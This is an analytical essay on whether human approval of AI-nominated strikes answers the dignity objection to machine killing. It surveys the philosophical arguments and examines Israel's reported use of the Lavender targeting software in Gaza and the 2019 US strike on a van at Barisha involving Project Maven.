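# Does a human decision to fire answer the dignity objection when AI picks the target?

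## The dignity objection to machine killing and what a human decision is supposed to add

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Lawyers, philosophers and campaigners have pressed for a ban on such weapons since the early 2010s, partly because they believe killing by machine violates human dignity, the standing that every person has and others must respect, whatever that person has done. They argue that at no point in the process is the victim recognised as a person. In their view, even a lawful, correctly identified target is wronged when no human being makes the choice to kill. Some governments have since raised this argument in the UN's talks on conventional weapons, according to ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

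Armed forces also use AI decision-support systems, software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to people, who formally decide. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* describes examples including Project Maven, which the United States launched in 2017 to analyse drone video and which now highlights potential targets on a screen, and Ukrainian software that sends Russian positions to artillery units in real time. The head of the American agency that runs Maven has called it a tool for decision-making and not a decision-maker. The common reply to the dignity objection relies on the same distinction, holding that the objection no longer applies if a human approves each strike. UN diplomats in effect apply this reasoning in their talks on autonomous weapons, where decision-support systems are not a formal topic because, in theory,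 humans still make the targeting decisions.

### From data to attack

A strike that starts from intelligence has four steps. First, people and sensors gather data. Second, analysts or software compare the data with a target profile, the set of features that mark a person or object as a target. A match leads to a nomination, which proposes that person or object for attack. The third step is approval, in which a human authorises the strike, and the fourth is the attack.

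| Step | Autonomous weapon system | AI decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The weapon's sensors scan an area after activation | Analysts and software collect phone records, video and other intelligence |
| Nomination | Software matches what the sensors detect to a target profile | Software matches people or places in the data to a target profile |
| Approval | Nobody approves the particular target; a person approved the activation | A person authorises the strike on the particular target |
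| Attack | The weapon fires | A crew, pilot or gunner fires |

The approval step, not the hardware, separates the two columns. In *No Right To Mercy*, a critical review of the dignity arguments, Zając (2020) classifies a platform as an autonomous weapon even if it only marks targets, provided other units then attack them automatically.

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, describes a harder case in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). An enemy commander is in a building that also holds civilians, and a weapon can go in, find him and attack only him. Heyns thinks such a weapon could remain under "meaningful human control", since a human chose the target, the space is confined and the strike comes soon after launch. With decision support, the machine nominates the target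 and a person carries out the attack. It is far from obvious that a person's approval at the end of the process can replace a person's choice of target at the beginning.

### Why better accuracy would not answer the objection

In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey sorts the objections to autonomous weapons by what they depend on. Some concern what machines can do, above all whether they can tell civilians from fighters and weigh civilian harm against military gain. Others concern consequences, such as a greater readiness to go to war. The dignity arguments belong to another group, which rests on the need for human judgement whatever the results. Heyns makes the same distinction with two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?"

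The distinction between accuracy and dignity applies to the human reviewer as well as the machine. Suppose an analyst notices that the software has flagged a schoolteacher by mistake and removes him from the list. This makes the process more accurate, which is a good reason to employ the analyst. But the analyst could do this by checking one database against another, without considering whether the people who stay on the list should die. So when an army defends human approval by pointing to the errors that reviewers catch, it answers the accuracy objection but not the dignity objection.

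In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer, political scientists who favour a ban, also had a tactical reason for separating the dignity objection from the argument about civilian deaths. They feared that campaigners who relied on civilian deaths would lose the argument once the technology improved. They also disliked its implication that a machine killing soldiers is unobjectionable as long as it spares civilians.

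### Four versions

The philosopher Peter Asaro bases his version of the objection on delegation. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he starts from the premise that taking a human life requires an informed and considered human judgement, which a machine cannot make. He concludes that people and states have a duty not to give "a machine or automated process" the authority or the capability to initiate lethal force independently.

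Much of the argument's support comes from law. Asaro finds the requirement of human judgement implicit in the law of armed conflict. As Sharkey explains his view, the rules of that law are quite unlike the rules of chess. She illustrates this with the Red Cross's guidance on when a civilian counts as a fighter. The civilian's act must reach a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and aim to help one side to the detriment of the other. Someone has to interpret each of these conditions on the spot. Heyns adds that people cannot delegate a power they lack, and that no human being has the authority to kill without applying their mind.

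Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, objects to Asaro's claim, made in one of his later talks, that people who are killed deserve a valid reason. Saxon argues that soldiers have never owed their enemies an explanation, and that civilians who die in a lawful attack seldom learn why it was made. This seems right, but it is an argument only against a duty to give the victim a reason, not against the weaker demand that somebody should have had one.

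Heyns argues instead from what happens to the target. He says dignity forbids treating a human being as an object with merely instrumental value, or with none. Someone under attack by an autonomous weapon has no avenue, "futile or not", for appealing to the enemy's humanity, because a machine is on the other side. Whoever uses the weapon therefore reduces that person to an object for destruction. Heyns thinks the timing makes this worse, because the people who program or activate the weapon make the decision to kill in advance and in the abstract, as a legislature does when it fixes a death sentence for everyone who meets certain criteria. Appeals for mercy rarely succeed in war, but he thinks it matters that they can. His example is Franz Stigler, a German pilot who in December 1943 escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down.

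Zając finds it implausible that killing by machine treats people as objects in a way that killing by soldiers does not. Soldiers fire at threats, he argues, and while the threat lasts they can seldom attend to anything else about the person who poses it. A machine would treat the enemy as a threat no more than soldiers do, and since it has no life to protect, it might take more risks to capture him alive. This is hard to dispute as a description of ordinary combat, but it doesn't address the argument about mercy. Zając concedes that this is the only dignity argument that is valid and doesn't reduce to another kind of argument, though he thinks it is too weak to justify a global ban.

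Rosert and Sauer argue that automated killing is wrong because of how the process represents the victim. In their view, every human being, combatant or civilian, has a right to be recognized as human in death. Automated killing treats the victim as a data point, and the machinery has no conception of what it means to take a life. It therefore violates dignity no matter who dies or how precise the weapon is. They answer the objection that the victim is dead either way by arguing that the difference matters to the dying person and even more to the society that does the killing. A society in which no soldier has a death on their conscience has outsourced the moral burden of war and risks losing touch with humanitarian norms.

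The last version of the objection concerns motive. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections. The first is that moral judgement cannot be written down as a list of rules for a machine to follow. The second applies even if a machine always does what a good soldier would do. They argue that killing in war should be done for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons at all, so something is morally amiss even when it kills the right person. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier whom we would hesitate to send to war, because he obeys every rule of war but does not care about what the rules protect. They think this objection counts against using such machines but can be outweighed by other considerations.

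Zając answers that we distrust the sociopath because of how we expect him to behave, since we think he will break the rules sooner or later. He also points out that people enlist for adventure, for a living, or because their fathers did, and that a strict test of motive would disqualify most soldiers in most just wars. This is a serious difficulty for Purves and colleagues, and it is also awkward for anyone who relies on the human approver. If people so often kill for poor reasons or none, adding a person to the process provides someone who could act for the right reasons, but no assurance that he does.

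### What "recognition" means here

These arguments appeal to a kind of respect that soldiers can show without thinking well of the people they shoot. In *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), the philosopher Stephen Darwall called it recognition respect and distinguished it from appraisal respect, which is esteem for someone's character or achievements and can be earned or forfeited. To give someone recognition respect is to treat the fact that they are a person, whatever their merit, as a limit on what one may do to them when deciding how to act. A soldier may despise a militia leader for the massacres he ordered and still owe him recognition respect, which the soldier shows by ceasing fire when the man raises his hands.

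Recognition in this sense means giving weight to a person's standing, which is unrelated to recognising a face. Software can match a photograph to a name without error even when nobody in the process has given that person's standing any weight.

Zając doubts that recognition requires anything beyond obeying the law. He argues that we cannot look into soldiers' minds, and that an enemy's right is to certain treatment, which the law of war already specifies: no needless killing, no gratuitous suffering, and protection after surrender. If he is right, a machine that follows the law does everything recognition requires. Darwall's account suggests a reply. Recognition happens in a decision, and decisions leave evidence. We can ask what information the person who approved a strike had, how long he had to decide, and whether he was free to refuse, without needing to know his private feelings.

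### The sceptics

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher made the main case against dignity arguments in a 2016 book chapter, where he complains that the concept has been inflated. As Zając summarises the charge, writers stretch dignity when they apply it to humanity in general instead of to individuals, when they use it for any immoral act and not only for grave violations of basic rights, and when they use the word to end a conversation, as though disgust were an argument. Birnbacher's own account is narrow. Sharkey reports that he takes dignity to imply rights to freedom from severe humiliation, a minimum of freedom of action, help in severe need, a minimum quality of life, and protection from being used merely as a means to other people's ends.

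Birnbacher then asks whose dignity an autonomous weapon could violate. He rules out soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out of it. He does not accept that civilians are demeaned when a machine makes the decision, but he thinks dread can violate their dignity. An unpredictable and inscrutable weapon, usually held by only one side, can cause mental suffering on a scale that he is willing to compare with other assaults on dignity. But remote-controlled missiles and drones cause dread too. If Birnbacher is right, the human approver is close to irrelevant, because people who live under the aircraft are no less afraid when an officer has authorised the strike.

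Birnbacher's critics object to his exclusion of soldiers, and they have the stronger argument on this point. Zając, who accepts most of Birnbacher's framework, notes that a combatant whom the enemy may lawfully kill still has claims about how he is killed. The enemy may not, for example, kill him by treachery or in a way that causes unnecessary suffering. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, adds that if dignity is the intrinsic worth of every human being, soldiers have it as much as anyone, and that against machines they are the weaker party. Sharkey offers an easy reply to the complaint about applying dignity to the whole species, arguing that each delegation of a decision to kill may offend the dignity of the individual whom the machine kills, so the objection need not refer to humanity at large.

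The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Rosert and Sauer respond that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are also vague, and that the law of war could not do without them. That is true, but those terms have long been used to establish who did what to whom. Zając adopts Birnbacher's fair condition that anyone who alleges a violation of dignity should name the person who suffers it, the wrong, and the mechanism that causes it.

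Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, accepts dignity as a status that limits what others may do and offers a test for whether an action respects it. An action in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if and only if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimizes incidental harm to them. A machine passes this test when it functions as a responsible combatant would.

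The argument for the test uses invented cases. An officer called Gamma must capture a position in a just war. Gamma believes that the only troops available will attack civilians, but also has a future machine that can tell civilians from fighters with great accuracy. Kahn thinks considerations of dignity permit Gamma to send the machine, and require it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians. In another case, Gamma has decent troops who would probably respect the distinction between civilians and fighters, and a machine that would do so even more reliably. Kahn holds that, other things being equal, Gamma must still send the machine.

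Killing by machine might express contempt for the person killed. Kahn illustrates this worry with a university that sends a robot to clear vermin from a derelict building. Few people would object to that, but many would if the robot were hunting human beings. Kahn accepts the worry but holds that basic dignity has priority over non-basic dignity when the two conflict. Torture, rape and enslavement violate basic dignity because they damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life, and a failure to protect civilians as well as one can probably violates it too. Expressing contempt towards a combatant does not damage that ability, so it more plausibly violates only non-basic dignity.

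This is the sceptics' strongest case, because anyone who insists on a human decision has to say how many civilian lives they would give up for it. One weak point is that Kahn's four conditions may leave something out. A soldier who fakes a surrender to shoot the enemies who come to accept it, when nothing else would have worked, may meet all four conditions, yet he has wronged the men he shot. Kahn could reply that no responsible combatant would do this. But then being a responsible combatant takes more than the four conditions, and the dignity objection may be about that extra requirement.

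The other weak point is that the ranking applies only where the two kinds of dignity conflict. If a commander can have both the machine's accuracy and a person's serious consideration, giving priority to civilians is no reason to remove the person. Decision support appears to offer both. On Kahn's test, though, human approval adds to dignity only if it makes strikes more necessary or more discriminating, and carelessly approving an accurate target nomination does not reduce dignity.

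### Five questions, and what an approval settles

The versions of the objection overlap, but they set different requirements for a human decision. These requirements can be sorted into five questions, each identifying a definite wrong, as Birnbacher's challenge demands. The grouping is this reference's own.

1. Did a human weigh the decision? Asaro demands considered judgement, and Purves and colleagues demand that it rest on the right reasons. The wrong is that someone died although nobody had considered whether he should.
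2. Was the target addressed as a person? Heyns borrows from Thomas Nagel the thought that force in war must remain a relation between persons, and Robert Sparrow has applied it to robots. Interpersonal address is the idea that whoever uses violence must direct it at a particular person for reasons that concern that person. The right to recognition in death that Rosert and Sauer assert points the same way.
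3. Were the grounds individual? An individualised determination is a decision based on facts about this person, not only on membership of a class. The question comes from Heyns's complaint about killing in the abstract. It has an obvious difficulty to face, because the law of war allows status-based targeting: attacks on people because they belong to an enemy force, whatever they are doing at the time.
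4. Could someone refrain? Heyns describes two barriers that an attack by human soldiers must pass. It has to be lawful, and a human being has to think it warranted in the particular case. Take the second away and people die whom a soldier would have let live.
5. What does the practice express? The expressive objection is the claim that a practice is wrong because of what it says about the people subjected to it. Kahn's vermin and the outsourced moral costs of Rosert and Sauer belong here.

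Requiring human approval answers part of the dignity objection by definition. If a person must authorise the strike, the machine does not start lethal force independently, which meets Asaro's duty as worded. The person can also act for reasons and feel pity, so the target no longer literally faces only a machine. This is enough for anyone who objects only to machines making the final decision.

A human decision to fire is not enough to answer the other versions of the objection. The principle behind Asaro's duty requires informed and considered judgement, and a person can authorise a strike without either quality. Approval alone also doesn't show that the approver knew anything about the target beyond a match with a profile, or that his superiors would have accepted a refusal. And what a practice expresses depends on how it is usually carried out, so a single approval cannot determine it.

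Heyns accepts that a human decision can answer the dignity objection if human control is meaningful. In that case, he writes, the problem of reducing people to objects does not arise. He does not insist on a separate human decision for every release of force, but someone must take the time to conclude that force is really necessary "in this particular case". Any power to override the machine must also be "a real power", which it is not if events move too fast for anyone to use it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, likewise observe that some of the arguments from principle support particularly strict readings of meaningful human control.

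Decision support is most likely to fail this condition when operations move fast. Saxon rejects the claim that machine killing demeans the dead, but he thinks it injures the living, because as the pace rises, the people responsible for operations lose the chance to reflect and use their judgement. He was writing about autonomous weapons, but an officer with a queue of target nominations is in much the same position. Nadibaidze lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the things that can make a human role nominal. She cites reports from Gaza of reviewers who approved targets within seconds, about twenty seconds in the best-known account. She also quotes the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who worries more that software will make human decisions "too robotic" than that it will replace the people who make them.

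## Lavender in Gaza: twenty seconds of human review

Lavender is software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to find suspected members of armed groups. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reported the twenty-second reviews in *‘Lavender’*, an article in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. The officers and the military agree that people authorised the strikes, but disagree about whether anyone weighed the decision to kill the particular man whom the software had marked.

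### From a score to a bombed house

The officers said that in Israel's earlier wars in Gaza, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. To authorise such a killing, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and contact details, and establish in real time when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided that any member of the military wing could be targeted this way, whatever his rank. It did not know who most of them were because, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war.

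Lavender supplied the names. Military data scientists trained it on information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which features these people had in common and looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The officers did not list the features, but a 2021 book that Abraham attributes to the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 suggests some for such a "target machine", such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often.

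In their June 2026 paper *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. They explain that the software combines many kinds of data, from phone locations and payments to family relations. In this type of machine learning, the developers have confirmed examples of one class, here militants, and a much larger group of people whose status is unconfirmed. Nobody in the data is labelled "civilian", so the results depend heavily on whom the developers count as a militant. One of the officers, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. They included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to give high scores to other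 civilians who communicated in similar ways.

Someone had to set the score above which Lavender marked a person as a target. According to B., the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. For about two weeks, intelligence staff used the list only as an aid. They then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90 percent of cases. After that, the officers said, the army authorised them to adopt the list wholesale. It asked them to treat a high score more or less as an order, and did not require them to find out why the software had marked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence.

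For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check of the person was to confirm that the target was a man. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said that he listened for a male voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Officers next entered the names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?". These programs followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of the targets entered his family's house. The officer then marked the house for bombing if the expected civilian deaths were within a limit the army had already set. The officers said the army attacked men at home, usually at night, because it was easier to find them there. One described the routine as putting hundreds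 of names into the system and waiting "to see who you can kill".

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces denied most of this in a statement to the *Guardian*. The IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the supposed system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and require commanders to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. The IDF added that a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target under the law of war, which the officers did not contest.

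The statement mostly describes what the directives require. Analysts under pressure may not carry out an independent examination even when the rules require it, so this part of the reply and much of the testimony could both be true. But the two accounts contradict each other over junior targets. The officers said the army itself had waived the examination for them, while the military says the duty applied throughout.

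The military's denial that any software predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with an earlier lecture by one of its own officers. In 2023 the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", spoke at Tel Aviv University, and Abraham obtained the footage and slides. He described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set the threshold, and people "of flesh and blood" made the final decisions. He may have been describing a different tool, but that would mean the military had built one very similar to the one it denies using.

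*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), an international law blog post comparing the two accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman publicly defended Lavender a few days after the investigation appeared, saying its purpose was to collect and analyze information about alleged Hamas targets.

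### How well the claims are supported

| Claim | Support | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software scored residents for likely membership of armed groups | The officers, and the 2023 lecture on a similar machine | Denies predicting who is a terrorist; calls Lavender a database |
| It marked up to 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | Denies that a kill list exists |
| Reviewers of junior targets checked only that they were men | More than one officer | Says analysts must examine every target independently |
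| The check took about 20 seconds | B. alone, about his own work | Gives no review time in its statement |
| About 10 percent of those marked were errors | The officers' account of an internal check | Gives no error rate in its statement |
| The army tracked marked men to their homes and bombed them there | Several officers, and soldiers in a 2026 film | Rejects the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes |

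The *Guardian* published the same allegations in the same week, but this adds little support because +972 had shared its officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). Human Rights Watch, in *Gaza*, also describes Lavender as a tool that rates people on their suspected links to armed groups, and calls the available information incomplete. Nobody outside the military has audited the error rate, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

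The same journalist gathered much of the later testimony. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage. Over three years they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel, whose faces and voices are disguised in the film. Much of the material had already appeared in +972, Local Call and the *Guardian*, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). The film adds detail about "Where's Daddy?", including the system's use of children's words to confirm that their fathers were home. The military's spokesman, quoted in Jewish News' *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel*, called the claims in the promotional material inaccurate and asked to see the whole film so that the military could answer each allegation.

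In the dispute over the film, the military has offered a more specific defence. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), it says its intelligence staff were often involved only at the start of planning, so they may have mistaken an early estimate for what commanders finally approved. The filmmakers answer that some of their sources took part in final authorisations. The military also acknowledges using numerical thresholds for expected civilian harm. It says these determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive.

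This defence is worth taking seriously because B. himself said that he spent 20 seconds "at this stage", so a more careful review could have followed. But the later step he described was a check for collateral damage, which concerns how many civilians are in the house. An officer can do that conscientiously while assuming that the man on the list is a militant. To rebut the charge about Lavender, the military would have to show that somebody reviewed the evidence about the man again at a later stage.

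A separate investigation, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, supports the claim that approval became easier. It traced the change to an order issued at 1pm on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on a much wider range of targets, including low-ranking fighters. This is good evidence about who could approve a strike, though it doesn't show how long they looked at the file.

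There is strong evidence that the army had a scoring tool and that it decided to pursue junior members in large numbers. The claim that reviewers adopted the list without examining the evidence rests on the accounts of several insiders, which the military contradicts. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own routine.

### What the totals measure

If reviewers had given 20 seconds to each of the 37,000 people on the list, they would have spent 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. One person working forty hours a week could finish in a little over five weeks. If 10 percent of the people were listed by mistake, that would be 3,700 people.

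Neither figure is a count of strikes or deaths. The 37,000 were people whom the software had marked as potential targets when the list was longest. The army bombed a marked man only if an officer had put him into a tracking program, he seemed to be at home, and the estimate of civilian deaths was within the limit. It may never have attacked many of the people on the list. The strikes also killed relatives and neighbours whom no software had marked, and sometimes missed the target. Three of the officers told Abraham about a strike on a family home when the intended target was out. The officers said that the army no longer checked who had died after strikes on junior targets, so they did not know whether they had killed the intended man.

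The 10 percent error rate is also uncertain. It comes from a sample, and if the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. The checkers apparently looked at whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, while the list was supposed to contain members of its military wing. If they counted policemen as affiliated, the share of people whom the army had no right to attack was higher than 10 percent.

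The error rate would also change with the threshold. Suppose the list has 37,000 names and 3,700 of them, or 10 percent, are wrong. If the army lowers the threshold and adds 10,000 people with weaker scores, half of them wrongly, the list then has 8,700 errors among 47,000 names, or nearly 19 percent. These additions are invented, but B. said that the army did attack at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that the software then began to mark civil defence workers and police officers.

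### Automation bias

Even if the military's directives were in force throughout, automation bias gives reason to doubt how independent the analysts' examinations would have been. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In errors of omission, people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In errors of commission, they follow a wrong recommendation despite having better evidence available. Approving a strike on a civilian whom the software has marked would be an error of commission.

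Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, produced both kinds in a laboratory. Students in a simulated flight task had to monitor instruments and respond to events. Some also had a computer aid that flagged events and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right and always in view. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who used it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

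Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for enemy or ally, and then one of the images again without its symbol. They had to identify it as enemy or ally and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answers. The robot's opinions were random, and the experimenters had warned participants that it could be wrong. Participants still changed their answers in most cases where it disagreed. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time and their final answers about 50 percent, no better than chance.

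These participants were not trained officers, and the task tested fleeting memory, so anyone might welcome a second opinion. The effect also varies between people. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them revise their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that training could help, but that a short course might increase over-reliance.

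The experiments therefore count against the military's account more than they explain the officers' account. In all three studies, people deferred even though the experimenters wanted them to use their own judgement, whereas the Lavender officers said the army had told them to defer. A reviewer who checks only a voice because he was instructed to is not showing a bias, and better training would not change what he does.

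His deference might be sensible if only accuracy matters. An officer who trusts a source that is right nine times in ten will make fewer mistakes than one who overrules it on a hunch. B. defended the system partly on these grounds, saying he had more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a reasonable point about error and revenge, but it doesn't show that a human weighed the decision, because the officer is supposed to avoid mistakes by deferring to the system instead of weighing the decision himself.

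### What makes an approval a decision

An approval can count as a decision about someone only if the approver might have said no for a reason concerning that person. This is a low standard. The approver must know something relevant, have time to consider it, and be free to act on it, but doesn't need to reflect deeply or have any particular feeling.

The voice check gives the reviewer too little information to judge whether to kill someone. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Checking for a male voice can't catch these mistakes, because the person with the phone is also male. Even when the check works, it only corrects the software, since being male is not a reason to kill someone. To weigh the decision, the reviewer would need to know at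 least why the software had marked this person, how strong the evidence was, and what he was supposed to have done or to be doing for the armed group.

How much time a reviewer needs depends on what he has to find out and how urgent the decision is. An officer on a ship may have only seconds to decide whether to shoot at an incoming missile, and he can still make a real decision if the relevant facts are in front of him. A strike on a suspect asleep at home is seldom so urgent. One of the officers told Abraham about a target they understood to be home at 8pm. The air force bombed the building at 3am, and nobody had used the seven hours in between to check again. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

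Even ninety of B.'s 20-second checks would take only half an hour, so they were short more because of what the army wanted him to find out than because he lacked time. A hundred analysts could have spent an hour on each person on the list in about nine weeks. Another officer defended the choice not to spend that time. He said that verifying a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's effort, but with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". The army may have been right that it could not examine every case and still fight at the pace it wanted, but anyone who defends the short checks on that ground is admitting that nobody weighed each decision.

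Freedom to refuse is harder to assess from the testimony. B. said that his superiors shouted for more targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel's 2026 essay in +972, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of similar pressure at the very top. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. These accounts describe pressure for volume, not a ban on refusing. An officer called C. described the effect on individual decisions, saying that nobody cared if something averted an attack because another 36,000 targets were waiting. A refusal could still have saved the man in question, but reviewers worked for an organisation that measured its success by the number of targets, which every refusal reduced.

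Figures for rejections and for time spent on each file would test the military's claim far better than a description of its procedures. If one in ten marked people was marked by mistake, reviewers who examine the evidence properly should reject about one in ten. A rejection rate close to zero would mean that they were not examining it, whatever the directives require.

### Could commanders have weighed the decision in advance?

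A defender of the army could accept everything the officers said and still argue that commanders had weighed the decision earlier. On this view, commanders decided that membership of the military wing was enough to make someone a target. They had the software tested, judged its accuracy acceptable, set a threshold and limited the civilian deaths that a strike could cause. The reviewer, in his 20 seconds, was only applying decisions that they had made with care.

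People often exercise judgement by setting rules, and sometimes they are right to. A general who orders an attack on an enemy battalion does not consider its soldiers one by one. Rules made in advance can also be fairer than choices made in anger, and anger was a real danger in October 2023. All the officers said that the attack of 7 October had strongly influenced the army's bombing policy, and B. described the early atmosphere as vindictive. A commander who thinks carefully about a rule may show more respect for the people it affects than a grieving officer who thinks about each of them.

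The problem with this defence is that a rule can't establish who falls under it. Commanders can decide in advance that the army may kill members of the military wing, but whether a particular man is a member depends on facts about him. They can also decide how much evidence is enough, as the law does when it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but in a trial somebody still has to apply that standard to the evidence against the defendant. According to the officers, the army used Lavender's score in place of that judgment. The battalion is different because its soldiers wear uniforms and carry weapons, so the general's order does not depend on a guess about who they are.

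The rules also changed. Commanders could claim to have weighed the risk of error at the threshold their staff had tested, but not at the lower thresholds used on days when there were too few targets. People other than commanders made some of the important choices. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This made sense to him at the time and seemed a serious decision only in retrospect. Developers made another such choice when they counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data. A decision made in advance can hardly count as considered if the person making it doesn't realise that it is about whom to kill.

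On the officers' account, humans weighed a policy, but for most junior targets nobody weighed whether to kill the individual. If the military's account is correct, analysts weighed that decision in each case. The military does not use the defence from rules, because it says it requires an individual assessment of every target.

Those who think that human approval answers the dignity objection have a further reason to avoid this defence. Commanders who use an autonomous weapon also exercise judgement in advance when they choose the target profile, test the software, set the limits and decide where and when to switch the weapon on. Heyns directed his comparison with a legislature at this kind of judgement. If it is enough for Lavender, it is also enough for a weapon that attacks without human approval, and approving each strike adds nothing needed to answer the objection.

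## The vehicle at Barisha, 2019: is the person inside addressed as a person?

Lavender's reviewers saw a name and a score. In an earlier American case, a commander got much less from the software, which only picked out a vehicle on a road at night. On 26 October 2019, US special operations forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, in the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. During the raid, American aircraft attacked a van a few hundred metres away, killing two men and maiming a third. A human commander ordered the attack, but it is much less clear that he directed it at the men in the van for reasons that concerned them.

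AI's role in the attack became public seven years later, in *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) combines Manson's disclosure with the survivor's account. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published this investigation in November 2026 with the news site The Intercept, which ran it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). According to Shabibi, the Americans had most of their surveillance on the compound when Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

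### The van

The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, was 35. He says he had finished a day's work at an olive press and that two friends were driving him home by the shortest route, through Barisha. The friends were cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30.

Most of what outsiders know about the next two minutes comes from a confidential Pentagon report of 2020, which the American broadcaster NPR sued to obtain. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi* (2023) reconstructs the sequence. At 11:26pm, troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought combatants moments before. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead of it. The troops watched it drive 165 metres, which would have taken about 25 seconds at 15 miles an hour, and did nothing to turn it back. At 11:27 an aircraft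 fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and then hit the van as it kept moving. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

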